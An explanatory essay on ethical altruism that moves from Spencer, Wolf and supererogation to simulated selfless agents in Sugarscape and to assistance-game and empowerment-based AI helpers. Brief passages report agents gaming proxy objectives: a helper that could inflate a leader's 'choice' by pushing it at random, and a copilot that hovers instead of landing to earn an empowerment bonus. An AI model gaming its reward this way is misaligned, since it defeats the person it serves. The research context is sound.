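In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer argued that altruism without egoism defeats itself. By pure altruism he meant that everyone pursues other people's happiness and nobody pursues his own. His central argument has roughly four steps:

1. If everyone pursues only other people's happiness, the only happiness anyone gets is the sympathetic pleasure of seeing others happy.
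2. Sympathetic pleasure requires someone else's pleasure to sympathise with.
3. If all pleasure were sympathetic, there would be nothing for the sympathy to start from.
4. Therefore, if everyone were a pure altruist, nobody would be happy.

Spencer compared people to a cluster of warm bodies, each producing heat and receiving it from the others. If they all stop producing heat and rely on what they receive, the whole cluster goes cold. Similarly, in the equations for a couple who care about each other's utility, both utilities are zero if both payoffs are zero and each person cares less about the other's utility than about their own payoff.

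The second and third steps are sound, but the first is mistaken because people can have pleasure without pursuing it. A woman who never seeks her own enjoyment can still enjoy the soup her husband cooks for her, so her payoff is not zero. In Spencer's comparison, pure altruists still produce heat but don't try to warm themselves.

Spencer also argued that people must be more egoistic than altruistic, because sympathetic pleasures are usually weaker than the pleasures they reflect, so their total can never be as large. This doesn't follow either, because one person can sympathise with many. If each of a teacher's twenty pupils gets one unit of pleasure from a school trip, and she feels a tenth of each pupil's pleasure, she gets two units from sympathy. If she gets one unit from the trip itself, her sympathetic pleasure is twice her direct pleasure.

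Spencer had a better argument about accepting gifts. Echoing Kant, he assumed that a right rule must be one that everybody could follow and benefit from. If everybody were a pure altruist, each person would have to give up pleasures for others and also accept the pleasures others gave up. Spencer thought no mind could be both extremely unselfish as a giver and extremely selfish as a receiver.

A pure altruist could accept a gift without being selfish if she believed that refusing it would hurt the giver more than accepting it. But Spencer is right about a selfless agent that considers only payoffs. Such an agent would want to refuse any gift that leaves the giver worse off, however much the agent itself might benefit, so two of them might leave the last seat on the bus empty. Utilitarians can usually avoid this because they count both people's interests and can give the seat to whoever is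 more tired.

Failing Spencer's test of universality may not make a rule wrong. "Let others go through the door first" is a good rule, even though nobody would get through if everyone followed it strictly. It works because people follow it loosely and someone eventually goes first. This defence suits a rule of manners better than a complete theory of right action, which should also tell people what to do when everyone else accepts it.

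Spencer's practical examples are more convincing. He describes a mother who breastfeeds for longer than her health allows and becomes too ill to look after her other children, and a clerk who works until he can no longer write, leaving himself and his aged parents poor and dependent on help from friends. People who neglect themselves often lose the ability to help anyone. But this only shows that altruists need food and sleep, not that they need to want these for their own sake, because a mother who rests so that she can care for her children is still acting for them.

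Spencer expected the conflict between people's own interests and those of others to fade as society improved. There would be less suffering to relieve, he thought, and helping would become a pleasure that people preferred to their lesser satisfactions. In his ideal society, people would therefore not experience altruism as a sacrifice, since it would not reduce their own happiness.

### Saints, selves and heroes

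Susan Wolf's essay *Moral Saints* (1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and describes two kinds. The Loving Saint is happy when others are happy, so she gives up her time and money gladly. The Rational Saint cares about his own happiness as much as anyone does, but sacrifices it because he thinks it is his duty. The two may behave in the same way, but only the Rational Saint gives up his own happiness by doing so.

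Wolf finds neither kind of moral saint an attractive ideal. Someone who spends every spare hour fighting famine has no time to learn the oboe, read Victorian novels or improve her backhand. Wolf argues that morality is not the only thing that makes a life good, and that we can reasonably not want to be as moral as possible, though she does not say that it is wrong to be a saint. Her argument counts against Comte's hope that people would organise their whole lives around others, but it does not refute ethical altruism as an account of right action.

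Hampton (1993) argues in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self* that some self-sacrifice is not morally good, because the person making it fails to respect her own worth or does not authentically choose it. For example, a wife might have deferred to her family for so long that she can't say what she would like for dinner. Her family benefits, and she has given up a great deal, but it would be odd to hold her up as a model of good conduct.

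Railton (1984) discusses a related worry about consequentialism, that living up to morality may alienate people from their friends, feelings and commitments. A man who visits his wife in hospital only because this produces the most good overall seems to have missed something. Railton answers that someone can accept a consequentialist standard without consulting it in every decision. If the world goes better when husbands visit their wives out of love, a consequentialist should want them to do so. An ethical altruist could defend leisure and hobbies in the same way, but this would justify playing the oboe only because it makes people better company or more effective helpers, and most people don't play it for those reasons.

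A more common response is that great sacrifices are admirable but not required. Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*. J. O. Urmson's standard example, from *Saints and Heroes* (1958), is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. They can admire him, but they could not have blamed him for failing in his duty if he had stayed where he was. The encyclopedia entry *Altruism, Ethical* takes a similar view of everyday help. It recommends that everyone help sometimes so that nobody has to sacrifice himself completely.

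This leaves open how much help is required. *Beneficence and Self-Love* (1993), written from a Kantian perspective, opens with the question of what we must do for others besides respecting their rights. Kantians usually answer that we must make other people's good one of our aims, but have some freedom to choose whom to help, when and how much. On this view, the woman with the free weekend may rest, provided that she doesn't rest every time somebody needs her, so a single weekend is little evidence of whether she does her duty.

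### What a sacrifice is worth

If heroes are admirable partly because of what they give up, sacrifice may seem to make an act better. Suppose two women each pull a drowning child out of a river. One is a lifeguard in no danger, and the other can barely swim. Most of us would admire the second woman more, although both women saved a child's life.

But if cost were good in itself, people could improve their good deeds by making them costlier to themselves. A blood donor would do better to walk ten miles to the clinic in the rain than to take the bus. That seems foolish, and a utilitarian would call it worse, because the walk makes the donor miserable and benefits nobody. We probably admire the weak swimmer for her willingness to take the risk for the child's sake, and the lifeguard may be just as willing but had no chance to show it.

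On this view, cost is evidence of a motive. Suppose half the people in a town care about strangers and the other half only want praise. A charity asks for 5 euros, and 90% of the first group and 80% of the second give it. About 53% of the donors then care about strangers, hardly more than the 50% in the whole town. If the charity asks for 50 euros, and 60% of the first group but only 10% of the second give it, the figure rises to about 86%. The larger gift is better evidence because most people who only want praise don't think praise is worth 50 euros.

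The evidence depends on the rewards staying the same. If the charity engraves the names of everyone who gives 50 euros on a wall, and 60% of the people who want praise now give that much, the share of donors who care about strangers falls back to half. Asking for a larger donation is therefore not enough to test donors' motives. In the Elaine experiment, Batson separated the motives by varying how unpleasant it was to refuse to help, instead of how unpleasant it was to help.

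Cost does matter in itself to what helpers are owed afterwards. If the weak swimmer ruins her coat and spends a week in bed, the child's parents have a reason to replace the coat and bring her meals. They have no such reason to compensate the lifeguard. But this difference in what the parents owe doesn't make one rescue more right than the other.

### Judging people by their sacrifices

Suppose an inspector at a housing office judges three clerks by how many unpaid hours they spend helping applicants. Anna stays late for five hours a week to explain the forms to anyone who finds them confusing. Ben also stays late for five hours, but uses them to move his friends' applications up the list. Carla deals with applications in order, tells people the truth about their chances, and goes home on time.

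The inspector would rank Anna and Ben equally and put Carla last, although Ben is the only one who wrongs anybody. Still, if an applicant collapsed on the stairs and Carla walked past because it was already five o'clock, that would be a serious fault, and a test of whether she would give up ten minutes for somebody in trouble would reveal it. Such tests are good at identifying people who are indifferent to others, but much worse at identifying people like Ben, whose concern for some people makes him unjust to the rest.

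The inspector could catch Ben with a case in which helping one person means cheating another, such as a friend asking each clerk to backdate an application. The clerk ought to refuse, but if the inspector records only whether the clerk helped, refusing counts as a failure. Researchers who test machines by whether they help have the same problem if helping is the right choice in every situation they include.

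The inspector also has to decide how to measure sacrifice. If Anna is like Wolf's Loving Saint, she enjoys her extra hours more than anything she could have done at home. She gets full credit if the inspector counts hours and none if he counts lost happiness, though the applicants get the same help either way.

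## A simulated society of selfless agents

Spencer could only reason about what would happen if everybody were a pure altruist. Programmers can simulate a version of this with agents that ignore their own losses, but hardly any have done so.

### How rare such agents are

One would expect to find such agents in machine ethics, which *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues) describes as the field that brings moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews papers on learning agents and sorts them by ethical theory. It lists eleven under consequentialism, twelve under deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), four under virtue ethics, thirteen under the values of human experts, and five under "others", with two papers appearing under two headings. No heading mentions altruism.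 The review modelled its search on an earlier one by Tolmeijer and colleagues, who also analysed their 49 papers by type of theory.

An ethical altruist could exist even though the table has no heading for one. Ethical altruism is a kind of consequentialism, and Vishwanath and colleagues counted a paper as consequentialist unless it explicitly encoded rules or norms, so an altruistic agent could be in the consequentialist row. Their search covered only reinforcement learning work published before January 2024, and would have missed the robots that evolved to share food, which biologists built for a different purpose. Still, the table suggests that few people in machine ethics have set out to build an ethical altruist.

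Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, set out to build a purely altruistic agent. They programmed three kinds of agent (an ethical altruist, a utilitarian and an ethical egoist) and compared societies made up entirely of one kind. *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2024) describes a smaller experiment with the same algorithm.

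### Sugar, spice and combat

Both experiments use Sugarscape, a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996 to study how simple rules for individuals can produce patterns in a society. Its world is a grid where an agent that walks off one side reappears on the opposite side. Some cells hold sugar, spice or both, which grow back after an agent takes them. Each agent carries a store of the two and uses some up at every step. On its turn, it moves to a cell within its range and collects what is there. It starves if it runs out of supplies, and otherwise dies of old age after 60 to 100 steps.

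Agents also have children, trade, lend, leave inheritances and catch diseases. They belong to tribes, and an agent can kill a member of another tribe by moving onto its cell. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski (2025) explain in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* that the richer agent always wins. The winner takes part of the victim's store, up to a fixed limit, and the rest disappears.

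An agent's ethical rule determines only where the agent moves. Trading, lending and reproduction happen automatically when neighbouring agents meet the conditions for them. Unlike a dictator in the dictator game, a selfless agent therefore cannot decide to give a hungry neighbour some sugar. It helps others mainly by leaving food for them or by dying.

### How an agent scores a move

The scoring method comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who proposed in 1789 that people could judge an action by adding up the pleasures and pains it causes. For each possible move, the agent estimates how much happiness the move would bring to itself and to each neighbour it affects. Kremer-Herman and colleagues calculate one individual's happiness as

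h = cp[e(i + d) + γe′(i′ + d′)]

Here c is how certain the result is, and p allows for how soon it will come. Intensity is i, duration is d, and extent, which for Bentham meant the number of people affected, is e. The letters i′, d′ and e′ are estimates of the same three things for a later reward. The discount factor γ is set to 0.5, so the later reward counts half as much. If c, p, e and e′ are all 1, i is 3, d is 1, and i′ and d′ are both 2, the happiness is 4 plus half of 4, or 6.

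"Happiness" here means gains of sugar and spice, so it is a payoff in the sense used for money games. The agent combines these payoffs into a score:

score = s × (own happiness) + (1 − s) × (sum of the neighbours' happiness)

The number s, the agent's *selfishness factor*, is 1 for the egoist, 0.5 for the utilitarian and 0 for the altruist. The agent makes the move with the highest score. According to Kremer-Herman and Gupta, the agent also divides the score by the size of its neighbourhood, which doesn't change how two moves compare if they affect the same number of neighbours.

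To explain the three rules, Kremer-Herman and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that can save either its passengers or some bystanders. The egoist car saves the passengers, the altruist car saves the bystanders, and a simple utilitarian car saves the larger group. This example is confusing because the car and its passengers are not the same individual. If the car lets its passengers die, they suffer the harm, so it would be odd to call the car selfless. The agents in Sugarscape are a better example because an agent that leaves food for its neighbour goes hungry itself.

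Suppose a starving agent can reach two cells. One has plenty of food, but a neighbour who is not very hungry would have liked a little of it. The other cell is bare. With invented payoffs, the scores are:

| Move | Agent's happiness | Neighbour's happiness | Score at s = 0 | Score at s = 0.01 | Score at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with food | 12 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.021 | 5.95 |
| Bare cell | −8 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | −4 |

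The selfless agent moves to the cell without food and starves to spare its neighbour a loss of a tenth of a unit, whereas an agent with a selfishness factor of 0.01 eats. The selfless agent gives up 20 units of payoff, but its own score is higher than if it had eaten.

That agent is still extremely generous, since it accepts any loss less than 99 times the gain to others. If eating made the neighbour lose a whole unit instead of a tenth, the agent would starve. It would then eat only if s were above 1/21, or about 0.048.

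A small positive s matters more when nobody else wants the food. Both moves then score 0 for the selfless agent because neither affects anyone else, so whether it eats or starves depends on how the program breaks ties. Any s above 0 is enough to make the agent eat.

### Which societies survive

Kremer-Herman and colleagues started each society with 250 agents in three tribes, spread 50 diseases among them, and ran the simulation for 5,000 steps, or at least fifty lifetimes. They used 500 random starting positions and ran each one four times, once for each of their three ethical rules and once for Sugarscape's original rule, which sends an agent wherever it can immediately collect the most. They also varied s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, giving every agent in a society the same value. They called a society "better" if it ended with more agents than it started with, "worse" if it ended with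 the same number or fewer, and "extinct" if no agents were left.

Nearly all the utilitarian societies did well, while more than half of the societies under each of the other three rules collapsed. Societies under all four rules lost many agents early on, in what Kremer-Herman and colleagues call the "murderous period". Those that recovered usually avoided collapse, and the results hardly changed in runs ten times as long.

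Kremer-Herman and Gupta give percentages for the smaller experiment, which had 100 starting positions for each value of s:

| Selfishness factor | Extinct | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 67% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.01–0.05 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.06–0.49 | 1–1.8% | 0% | 98.2–99% |
| 0.50 (utilitarian) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51–0.80 | 1–1.8% | 0–0.2% | 98.2–99% |
| 0.81–0.85 | 5.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% |
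| 0.86–0.90 | 21% | 1.8% | 77.2% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 56% | 1.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.96–0.99 | 66.7% | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| 1 (egoist) | 62% | 2% | 36% |

As selfishness (s) rises above 0.8, societies fail more and more often. At the other end of the scale, outcomes improve sharply between 0 and the next few values. An agent with an s of 0.05 gives others nineteen times as much weight as itself, and societies of such agents almost always flourish. Kremer-Herman and Gupta conclude that a society can survive slightly too much generosity more easily than slightly too much greed.

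### Starving, walking into attack and getting rich

According to Kremer-Herman and colleagues, altruists commonly sacrifice themselves by starving voluntarily or by moving within range of an agent that can kill them. They starve because each neighbour who wants the food lowers the score for eating it, while their own hunger doesn't affect the score. The neighbours reason in the same way on their own turns, so they may leave the food uneaten too. Kremer-Herman and Gupta report that agents sacrifice themselves even when nobody takes advantage of it.

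A selfless agent walks into an attack because its score includes its killer's loot but not its own death. Suppose the agent has 30 units and the limit on loot is 2. If it lets a richer agent kill it, the killer gains 2 units and the other 28 disappear. The selfless agent counts this as a gain of 2. This is an extreme case of the wasteful gift, and the recipient is always richer than the giver.

The other agent's reason for attacking is less clear. If it is also an altruist, it ignores its own loot and should count the victim's loss, so under the formula it would normally leave the victim alone. It might still kill if the remaining neighbours gained more from having one fewer competitor than the victim lost. The two papers attribute the deaths to the victims' self-sacrifice and don't discuss the attackers' reasons.

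The survivors of altruistic societies are richer on average than utilitarian agents. Kremer-Herman and colleagues explain that the few agents whose circumstances don't require a sacrifice keep collecting food without competition. They gather in single-tribe enclaves, where agents can't attack one another and can trade and lend instead of dying for one another.

Mean wealth is also a poor measure of how well a society is doing, because it leaves out the dead. Suppose ten agents have 10 units each. If eight of them starve and the other two reach 25 units each, mean wealth rises from 10 to 25 even though total wealth falls from 100 to 50. In the simulation, utilitarian societies had less wealth per agent but far more agents and more total wealth.

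### Equal concern or a little self-concern

Kremer-Herman and colleagues emphasise that utilitarian societies do far better than selfish or selfless ones. This is true of completely selfish and completely selfless societies, but they also report that mostly altruistic societies do about as well as utilitarian ones, and they put the safe range at roughly 5% to 85% selfishness. In the smaller experiment, the utilitarians' 100% survival rate is only slightly better than the 98% or 99% achieved by nearly every other society with s between 0.01 and 0.80. Those other societies had an average extinction rate of about 1.3%. If utilitarians had the same true rate and the runs were independent, about a quarter of batches of 100 runs would still have no extinctions.

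The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer caring equally about oneself and others over caring mostly about others. It shows a large difference between the selfless agent and the economists' pure altruist, because an agent with even a little concern for itself usually survives in Sugarscape.

In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025) let agents change their own selfishness, s. At the end of each turn, an agent works out how many steps its stores would last. If the number has fallen since the previous turn, the agent raises s by 0.01. Otherwise it lowers s by 0.01, unless s is already 0. Of 200 societies of ordinary altruists, with s fixed at 0, 83 died out. When the altruists started at 0 but could adjust s, 61 died out.

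This improvement is surprisingly small, since fixing s between 0.01 and 0.05 prevented nearly all extinctions in the 2024 experiment. Kremer-Herman and Jiang think the adjusting altruists did not become selfish enough during the murderous period, but their average selfishness rose to about 5% then, and a fixed 5% had been enough before. It is likelier that many agents were at exactly 0 despite the higher average, because an agent that has just risen to 0.01 drops back after one good turn. Adjusting also harmed the utilitarians, whose selfishness fell steeply at the start. Thirteen of their 200 societies died out, compared with none when s stayed at 0.5.

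The adjusting altruists later settled at an average selfishness of about 25%. Kremer-Herman and Jiang counted each extinct society as zero in this average, and nearly a third of the altruist societies were extinct. The average among the survivors must therefore have been about 36%, a good deal closer to equal concern.

The extinction rate for societies of ordinary altruists also changed between the two experiments, falling from 67% in 2024 to 41.5% in 2025, slightly below the egoists' 44.5%. Chance differences between starting positions are very unlikely to explain such a large drop. The second experiment used a newer version of the software, so the extinction rate probably depends on details of the program that have little to do with ethics.

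### How much depends on the design

A selfless agent's death may harm others, who lose a parent, a lender or a trading partner. An agent that foresaw this would often eat even when s is 0, just as Spencer's overworked clerk should have rested for his parents' sake. The agents in Sugarscape can hardly foresee it, because their formula has only one term for later rewards and halves it.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues compare their formula to the Bellman equation, a standard way of valuing a series of decisions. But the Bellman equation includes the value of every later step, discounting each one more than the last. Even including every later step would make little difference with γ at 0.5. If an agent could do its neighbours one unit of good on every future step, that help would be worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never adds up to more than 1. The agent would give up its whole future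 to save a neighbour slightly more than one unit now. With γ at 0.95, the same help would be worth up to 19 units, giving the agent a much stronger reason to stay alive. The collapse of the altruist societies is therefore evidence against selflessness combined with short foresight, and a society of far-sighted selfless agents might do much better.

Combat also affects whether a society survives. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski varied the number of tribes and the limit on loot in societies that followed Sugarscape's original greedy rule. With three tribes and a limit of 2, 71 of 200 societies died out. With four tribes and a limit of 3, 177 did. No utilitarian society died out under either setting. The comparison did not include altruists, so we don't know how many altruist societies would survive with less combat. Without any combat, altruists could not die by walking into an attack, but they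 could still starve.

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski also gave each agent in some greedy societies a basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice at every step. With three tribes and a limit of 2, this cut extinctions from 71 to 4. A basic income might help altruists even more, because they could eat without taking food that another agent wanted.

The altruist societies were also uniform, so every selfless agent lived among others that neglected themselves. Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed utilitarians with egoists and found that societies ended up better more than half the time once 40% of the starting population were utilitarian, and about three-quarters of the time at 60%. They left altruists out of the mixtures because purely altruist societies had done badly. But a selfless agent might do better among utilitarians, who would consider its hunger when choosing where to move, and worse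 among egoists, who would take whatever it left and kill it if they benefited.

In a model written for NetLogo, a programming environment for simulations, altruistic and selfish agents compete for space like plants spreading their seeds. The altruists die out under normal conditions, but can survive and even outnumber the selfish agents when the environment is harsh. These altruists have a fixed type and don't weigh other agents' happiness when choosing their actions, so the result doesn't apply directly to Sugarscape. Kremer-Herman and Jiang suggest starting a society with agents at every level of selfishness, from pure altruists to pure egoists. Their group, the Digital Terraria Lab, lists no later paper that tries this.

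## Agents whose only objective is another agent's good

An agent whose only objective is somebody else's good can't do much until it has some idea of what that good is. In Sugarscape everybody wants sugar and spice, so a selfless agent can work out what would help its neighbours, but a household robot may have to guess whether a woman walking towards a table wants the cup, the book or the phone on it. Engineers have tried making the agent infer the person's goal from what she does, or making it pursue something that would help her with almost any goal, such as giving her more options.

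### Learning what a person wants

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about those preferences and infer them from people's behaviour. Russell calls them "purely altruistic" because they attach no intrinsic value to their own well-being or even their existence. They would still have a reason to recharge, because they need power to help people.

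Russell had already helped to put the idea into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her.

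In the assistance game, a robot that sees the human make coffee every morning tries to get coffee for her. If it simply copied her reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself.

Sharing a person's reward gives the robot a reason to ask her questions. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and being interrupted by a question subtracts 1. The robot can expect 5 if it guesses and gets 9 if it asks. If it is already 95% sure she wants coffee, guessing is worth 9.5 on average, so it does better not to ask. Nobody has to program it to be curious or tactful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward is enough to make the robot learn and the human teach.

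"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example of teaching in which a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially thinks θ could be anything from 0 to 1. First she makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot then concludes that she likes staples much better than paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

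The robot has to take the woman's teaching into account. If she never taught, one of each would mean that θ was exactly 0.5, but if she does teach, it means only that θ is near 0.5. The robot should interpret an action in light of everything the person might have done instead, and what she should do depends on what the robot already believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

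Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, where a human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. They tried 500 different sets of preferences. An "expert" human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. When the human chose her route partly to inform the robot, she visited other good areas, and the robot afterwards lost less reward through its mistakes. The robot learned best if it expected her to be good but not perfect at getting what she wanted.

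Economists have long studied a similar problem with employees, who know things their employer doesn't and have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot has no such desires, so any conflict with its owner comes entirely from its ignorance of what she wants. This is true in the game because both players get the same reward by definition. For it to be true of a real robot, somebody has to build one that has this objective, and the preferences the robot considers possible have to include the owner's actual ones.

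### Larger and longer games

The office game has one unknown number and three possible actions for the robot. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a much larger game, set in Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build something without knowing what she wants to build. It uses a neural network to predict her actions and the reward, and plans several steps ahead. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they took to finish their buildings.

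There are limits to what any such assistant can guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that a human and an assistant repeat many times. In each round the human sees a fact about the world, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. The paper's methods guarantee the pair about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the total reward they could have earned by using the best joint plan from the start, minus a loss from learning. Over T rounds this loss grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

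Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, and an assistant may do far better in an ordinary kitchen. Still, an assistant with no interests of its own may miss more than a third of the good it could do because the two players can't work out the best way to coordinate.

Inference can also go wrong when the assistant misunderstands how people behave. If a woman walks to the fridge, forgets why she came and walks away, her behaviour reveals little about her goals, but an assistant that expects people to act efficiently may conclude that she likes walking to the fridge. An assistant that didn't need to know her goal would avoid this mistake.

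### Giving the leader more choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) designed an agent of this kind, a helper for another agent called the leader. The helper doesn't know the leader's goal and gets no reward when the leader reaches it. Its reward is an estimate of how much choice the leader has, because an agent with more choices can usually do better at whatever it is trying to do. Franzmeyer and colleagues claim to be the first to test unsupervised agents with purely altruistic objectives, where "unsupervised" means that nobody tells the helper what the leader wants or which acts would help.

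They measure choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* counts the different states that the leader can be in after n steps:

DC = number of states the leader can reach in n steps

*Entropic choice* also considers how likely the leader is to end up in each state:

EC = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

where p(s′) is the probability that the leader is in state s′ after n steps. This quantity is the entropy of the leader's future position, measured in bits. It is zero if the leader is certain to end up in one particular place, and largest if every reachable place is equally likely. *Immediate choice* applies the same formula to the leader's next action:

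IC = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a. It is the easiest of the three to calculate, because the helper doesn't have to predict where the leader will be many steps later.

Suppose the leader is in a room with three cells, and three more cells are behind a closed door. Opening the door raises the leader's discrete choice from 3 to 6. If the leader is equally likely to end up in each cell it can reach, its entropic choice rises from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. The helper therefore gets a higher reward for opening the door, even though it has no information about whether the leader wants to go through.

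The measures give different results if the leader rarely uses the door. If the leader ends up in each of the new cells only 2% of the time, discrete choice still doubles, but entropic choice rises only to about 1.91 bits. Immediate choice doesn't change until the leader is close enough for the open door to affect its next move. The results also depend on how far ahead the helper looks. If the door is five steps away and the helper looks only three steps ahead, opening it adds nothing to discrete or entropic choice.

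The helper could also cheat by moving the leader at random. Suppose the leader is standing still and the helper pushes it into one of four cells at random. The leader's future position now has an entropy of 2 bits, although the leader didn't choose any of it. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by calculating the leader's choice given the helper's own actions. The helper's push fully determines the leader's position, so the leader's choice is 0 bits. Opening and closing a door at random wouldn't increase the helper's reward either.

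Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in three kinds of environment. In small grid worlds, the helper could, for example, open a door for the leader. In a foraging game, the agents collected food, some of which took more than one agent to collect. In a game of tag, several agents chased the leader, and the helpers could protect it. An appendix adds a fourth environment, which involves resources. The main comparison was with helpers rewarded when the leader succeeded. The helpers that only maximised the leader's choices did about as well, and in some cases better.

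One likely reason a helper could do better without knowing the goal is that the leader's choice changes all the time, while a reward for the leader's success arrives only when the leader succeeds, which may be rare early in training. The tag result also makes sense because keeping the chasers away increases the leader's choice. A leader with a chaser on its left has to run right, but a leader that nobody threatens can go anywhere.

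Immediate choice, however, gives the helper more reward when the leader is undecided. A leader that is 99% certain to take one of two paths has an immediate choice of only 0.08 bits, while one equally likely to take either has a full bit. In tag this does little harm, because a leader that has time to hesitate is usually safe. It would be worse in a kitchen, where a cook who knows exactly what to do next would score lower than one who is unsure.

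### Helpers that increase a person's control

A year earlier, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had used a related measure called *empowerment*. Informally, a person's empowerment is how much her actions can affect what happens next. Du and colleagues define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

H is entropy, A is a series of actions, and S is the state they lead to. The formula takes the uncertainty about which state the person will end up in and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

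The subtraction removes variation due to chance. Suppose a woman has four possible actions, and each takes her to a different cell. Her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If a gale instead blows her into one of the four cells at random, whatever she does, her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Her entropic choice is 2 bits in both cases, because that measure removes the helper's influence but not the wind's.

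Useless options also don't increase a person's empowerment. Du and colleagues imagine a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more control than opening one of those two and the remaining door. They want the robot to clear her path and let her walk it herself. Carrying her might be faster, but the robot would have to know where she was going.

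In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person stood in a grid with heavy blocks around her that the robot could move. The researchers compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the robot guessed her goal from her moves. They ran 100 trials of each condition and counted a trial as a failure if she had not reached her goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

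| Helper | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment, quick approximation | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
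| Helper that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Inferring the person's goal works better when the robot has only two possible goals to consider and one of them is right. Otherwise, inference often fails when the robot puts a block on top of the goal and the person waits beside it. Because she has stopped moving, the robot gets no more evidence of what she wants, and they both stay there until time runs out. The empowerment helper is slower, but it doesn't get stuck this way because a block next to a person reduces her freedom to move.

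Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A "copilot" program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained for successful landings and 50 with one whose reward also included a small bonus for empowerment. They landed 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

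Doubling the success rate is impressive, but it is less clear that the players had more control. They rated the second copilot higher for letting them control the lander (an average of 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players commented that this copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters. The program used only a rough substitute for empowerment, which was how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten simulated random flights. A steady craft scores well on this measure and is also easier to land.

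If the bonus for empowerment was too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, which was the player's goal. It hovered because a lander has many possible futures in the air and hardly any on the ground.

### Later empowerment helpers

Du and colleagues' quick approximation works poorly in more complicated environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaced it with neural networks that learn to predict likely future states, with and without the person's current action as an input. The difference between the two predictions shows how much her action affects the future. In the grid with two blocks, the new helper eventually did as well as the old one. With more blocks, it did much better than the old one, which did worse than a helper that moved at random.

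Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. The helper's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | New empowerment helper | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
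| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new helper came first in every kitchen. But the random helper beat both older methods in two of the three, so those methods were weak competition here. Myers and colleagues also did not test their helper with real people. In one kitchen, the helper followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full and finishing that one might have been quicker.

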